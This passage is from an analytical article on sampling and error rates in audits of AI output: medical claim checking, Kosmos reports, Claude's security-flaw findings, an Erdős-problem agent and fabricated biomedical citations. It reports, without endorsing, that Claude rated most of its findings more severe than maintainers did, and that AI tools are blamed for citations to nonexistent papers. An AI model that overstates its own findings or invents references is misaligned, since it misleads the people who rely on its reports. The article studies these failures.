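Disputed claims were wrong twelve times as often as the others. With only five errors, that ratio could be from about 2 to 65, but chance alone would put three or more of the five among the 11 disputed claims less than 1% of the time. Masimov and colleagues sensibly recommend sending disputed claims to a human reviewer, but this would still miss most of the errors. If the same rates held across all 14,274 claims, the second judge would dispute about 520, of which about 140 would be wrong. Both models would accept about 310 other wrong claims.

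We can also estimate the first model's sensitivity. A manual audit of all 606 claims it flagged found 284 real errors. If it accepted another 452 wrong claims, it caught about 39% of the errors, and the published interval gives a range of 23% to 75%. Masimov and colleagues report that a single run caught 36% to 41% of the errors they confirmed, but that measures something slightly different. GPT-5.4 wrote new answers in each run, so a run may have missed an error only because its answers didn't contain it.

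They also report that only 1.7% of final answers, 32 out of 1,920, contained a genuine error. This figure includes only errors the checking model still flagged at the end. If 452 accepted claims were wrong and most of them survived the rewriting, there was about one undetected error for every four answers. Up to 24% of the answers could then contain one, or about 21% if the errors were independent.

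The 14,274 claims include many repeats, because each answer went through four retrieval methods. There are probably only about 3,600 different claims, taken from answers to 160 questions. The repeats don't bias the estimate for this list, but for judging how the results apply to a doctor's new question, the relevant sample is the 160 questions, not the 14,274 claims.

### Kosmos: three reports chosen as representative

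Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, and then writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 81 of the statements (79.4%) accurate and the other 21 wrong.

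Mitchener and colleagues published percentages for three kinds of statement. The counts below are the ones that fit those percentages.

| Kind of statement | Checked | Wrong | 95% interval for the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 55 | 8 (14.5%) | 6% to 27% |
| Literature review | 28 | 5 (17.9%) | 6% to 37% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 8 (42.1%) | 20% to 67% |

The 102 statements came from three reports that people had selected. If they had been a uniform random sample of everything Kosmos writes, the 95% upper bound on its overall error rate would be 28%. Errors within a report may also be related, which would widen the margin of error even if the reports had been chosen at random. With an intraclass correlation of just 0.1 and 34 statements per report, the 102 statements are as informative as about 24 independent ones, and the margin around the 21% error rate is 16 percentage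 points.

Another problem is that some statements changed during the audit. Experts could answer "unsure", and if a statement was malformed, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it or supplied more information before asking for a final verdict. That is a reasonable way to test whether the underlying science is right, but readers of other Kosmos reports see the original wording, so the audit may understate the share of statements that would mislead them.

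### Security flaws, most severe first

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for security flaws. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The other 367 were false.

For a uniform random sample of that size, the 95% upper bound would be about 6.3%. But Anthropic prioritizes flaws rated critical or high. As of May, the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical had been reviewed, a few of them by Anthropic itself. Flaws with those ratings made up about nine-tenths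 of the reviewed candidates but only 27% of all candidates.

By November, the firms hadn't reviewed 31,590 of the candidates. Without an assumption about those, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all of them are real, to 84%, if none are. Neither extreme is likely, but even a sample of 6,376 can leave a range this wide if it isn't random.

The error rate among reviewed flaws also fell, from 9.2% for the 1,900 that the firms had reviewed by May to 4.3% (193 false findings) for the 4,476 reviewed later. The later figures come from subtracting the May totals from the November totals. The drop could reflect better models or a different mix of software or severity.

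### Real flaws and serious flaws

The 94.2% figure counts a finding as correct if the bug is real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. The error rate is much higher if the model's severity rating must also be right. Of the 1,752 reviewed flaws that the model had rated high or critical, 9.4% were not real bugs, but 37.6% did not get a high or critical rating from the reviewers.

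An earlier, smaller review suggested that the model's severity ratings were more reliable. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. They inferred that if this rate held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

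The first 198 reports were a poor guide to the ones that followed. If they had been a uniform random sample, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement would have been about 16%. But of the 1,587 real flaws that the model had rated "high" or "critical", reviewers had rated 493, or 31%, below "high" by May. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the April review could include flaws that the model had rated lower. However, the May figure leaves out disagreements between "high" and "critical", so the full rate of disagreement for those flaws was probably above 31%.

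Maintainers have been stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug, and three false. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and findings with a maintainer's rating are a selected group too. Five findings from one project can't contradict a rate based on thousands, but they show how differently a maintainer and a security firm may judge the same kind of report.

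A random sample would settle much of this. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint for each of 7,349 findings, so anyone can later check that the details haven't changed. If it did the same for all 37,966 candidates, an outsider could pick 300 unreviewed ones at random. Reviewing those would add less than 5% to the reviews done so far. If 15 of the 300 were false, the upper bound on the false share of all unreviewed candidates would be 7.6%.

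### Erdős problems: checking everything the verifier passed

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent's own verifier marked 212 solutions as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded every one (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

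| Grade | Solutions |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for a question Erdős probably didn't mean | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 12 |

The mathematicians graded all 212 solutions, so there is no sampling error and no need for an upper bound. As with the AI medical scribes, the error rate depends heavily on the definition of an error. Of the solutions that weren't ambiguous, 68.5% were wrong if "wrong" means a flawed proof, and 93.5% were wrong if it means failing to answer the intended question.

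The grades are still somewhat uncertain. Most of the mathematicians who graded the first round weren't specialists in the relevant fields, and they put speed ahead of precision. Five mathematicians graded one solution to problem 1051. Four considered it correct, one considered a step too loose, and they still disagreed after a debate.

Finding out whether a result was new took longer than checking the proofs. Nine solutions looked new at one point, but the number fell to four as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions the agent found in existing papers, and a problem labelled "open" in the database may already have an answer.

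### Why approved findings can be 3% or 69% wrong

Automatic verifiers had approved both the cardiology claims and the Erdős solutions. About 3% of the approved cardiology claims were wrong, compared with 69% of the approved solutions that received a clear grade, but this doesn't mean that the medical verifier was better.

In the cardiology study, about 95% of the claims were already correct before the check, and the verifier caught only about 39% of the errors. For the Erdős problems, if none of the 488 attempts that did not pass was correct, the verifier stopped 78% of the 625 flawed solutions, not counting the ambiguous ones. Although it caught a larger share of errors, most of what it passed was still wrong because so few of the solutions were correct to begin with. The reliability of approved output therefore depends heavily on how hard the original task was, so an audit of one task is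 a poor guide to another.

Tests that compare a program's output with a known answer can also pass wrong work. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) compared two methods of helping language models write programs to analyse electricity grids. Among cases where the programs from both methods passed the numerical checks, engineering review confirmed that the program did the requested analysis in 88% with one method and 66% with the other.

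### A full scan for fabricated references

A study in *The Lancet* searched millions of biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 references to nonexistent research, in nearly 3,000 papers, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the study, said the number had grown twelvefold in three years. He attributes such references to researchers' use of AI tools in writing.

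A random sample would be a poor way to find errors this rare. If the scan covered two million papers, it detected a fabricated reference in about 0.15% of them. A random sample of 300 papers would have a 64% chance of including none of the affected papers. The scan also identifies the affected papers so that editors can correct them, whereas a sample would identify only those it included.

But a scan counts only the kinds of error it can detect. A program that checks whether a cited paper exists won't flag a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it. An expert who reads a sample of references can check for both problems, and can estimate how common unsupported citations are even if no program can detect them. The two methods therefore work well together if experts draw their sample from the references that passed the scan.

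### What these audits could have certified

The table shows what each audit could have established if its findings had been a uniform random sample. The last column gives the bound for a clean sample of the same size.

| Audit | Findings checked | Share wrong | 95% upper bound | Upper bound if none had been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masimov and colleagues, medical claims | 100 | 3.2% (weighted) | 7% | 3.3% |
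| Mitchener and colleagues, research statements | 102 | 20.6% | 28% | 2.9% |
| Carlini and colleagues, severity ratings | 198 | 11% | 16% | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 6,376 | 5.8% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

Only the cardiology audit comes close to a uniform random draw, so the lowest error rate that any of these samples could have certified for its whole body of output was about 3.3%. Certifying a rate of at most 1% would have taken at least 299 checks with no errors found. The cardiology error rate is currently known only to lie between 0.7% and 6.7%, and measuring it to within a fifth of its value would take about 3,000 checks.

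None of the published error rates is adjusted for mistakes by the experts. Masimov and colleagues acknowledge that one internist did all the clinical reviewing. If that internist caught 80% of wrong claims and never rejected a correct one, the estimated error rate would rise from 3.2% to 4.0% and its upper bound from about 7% to 9%.

The cardiology results also omit the cost of expert time. Masimov and colleagues put the total cost of their project at $51.82, but this covers only payments to the companies that supplied the models. Feng and colleagues similarly complain that claims about AI accelerating science tend to present the successes and leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.
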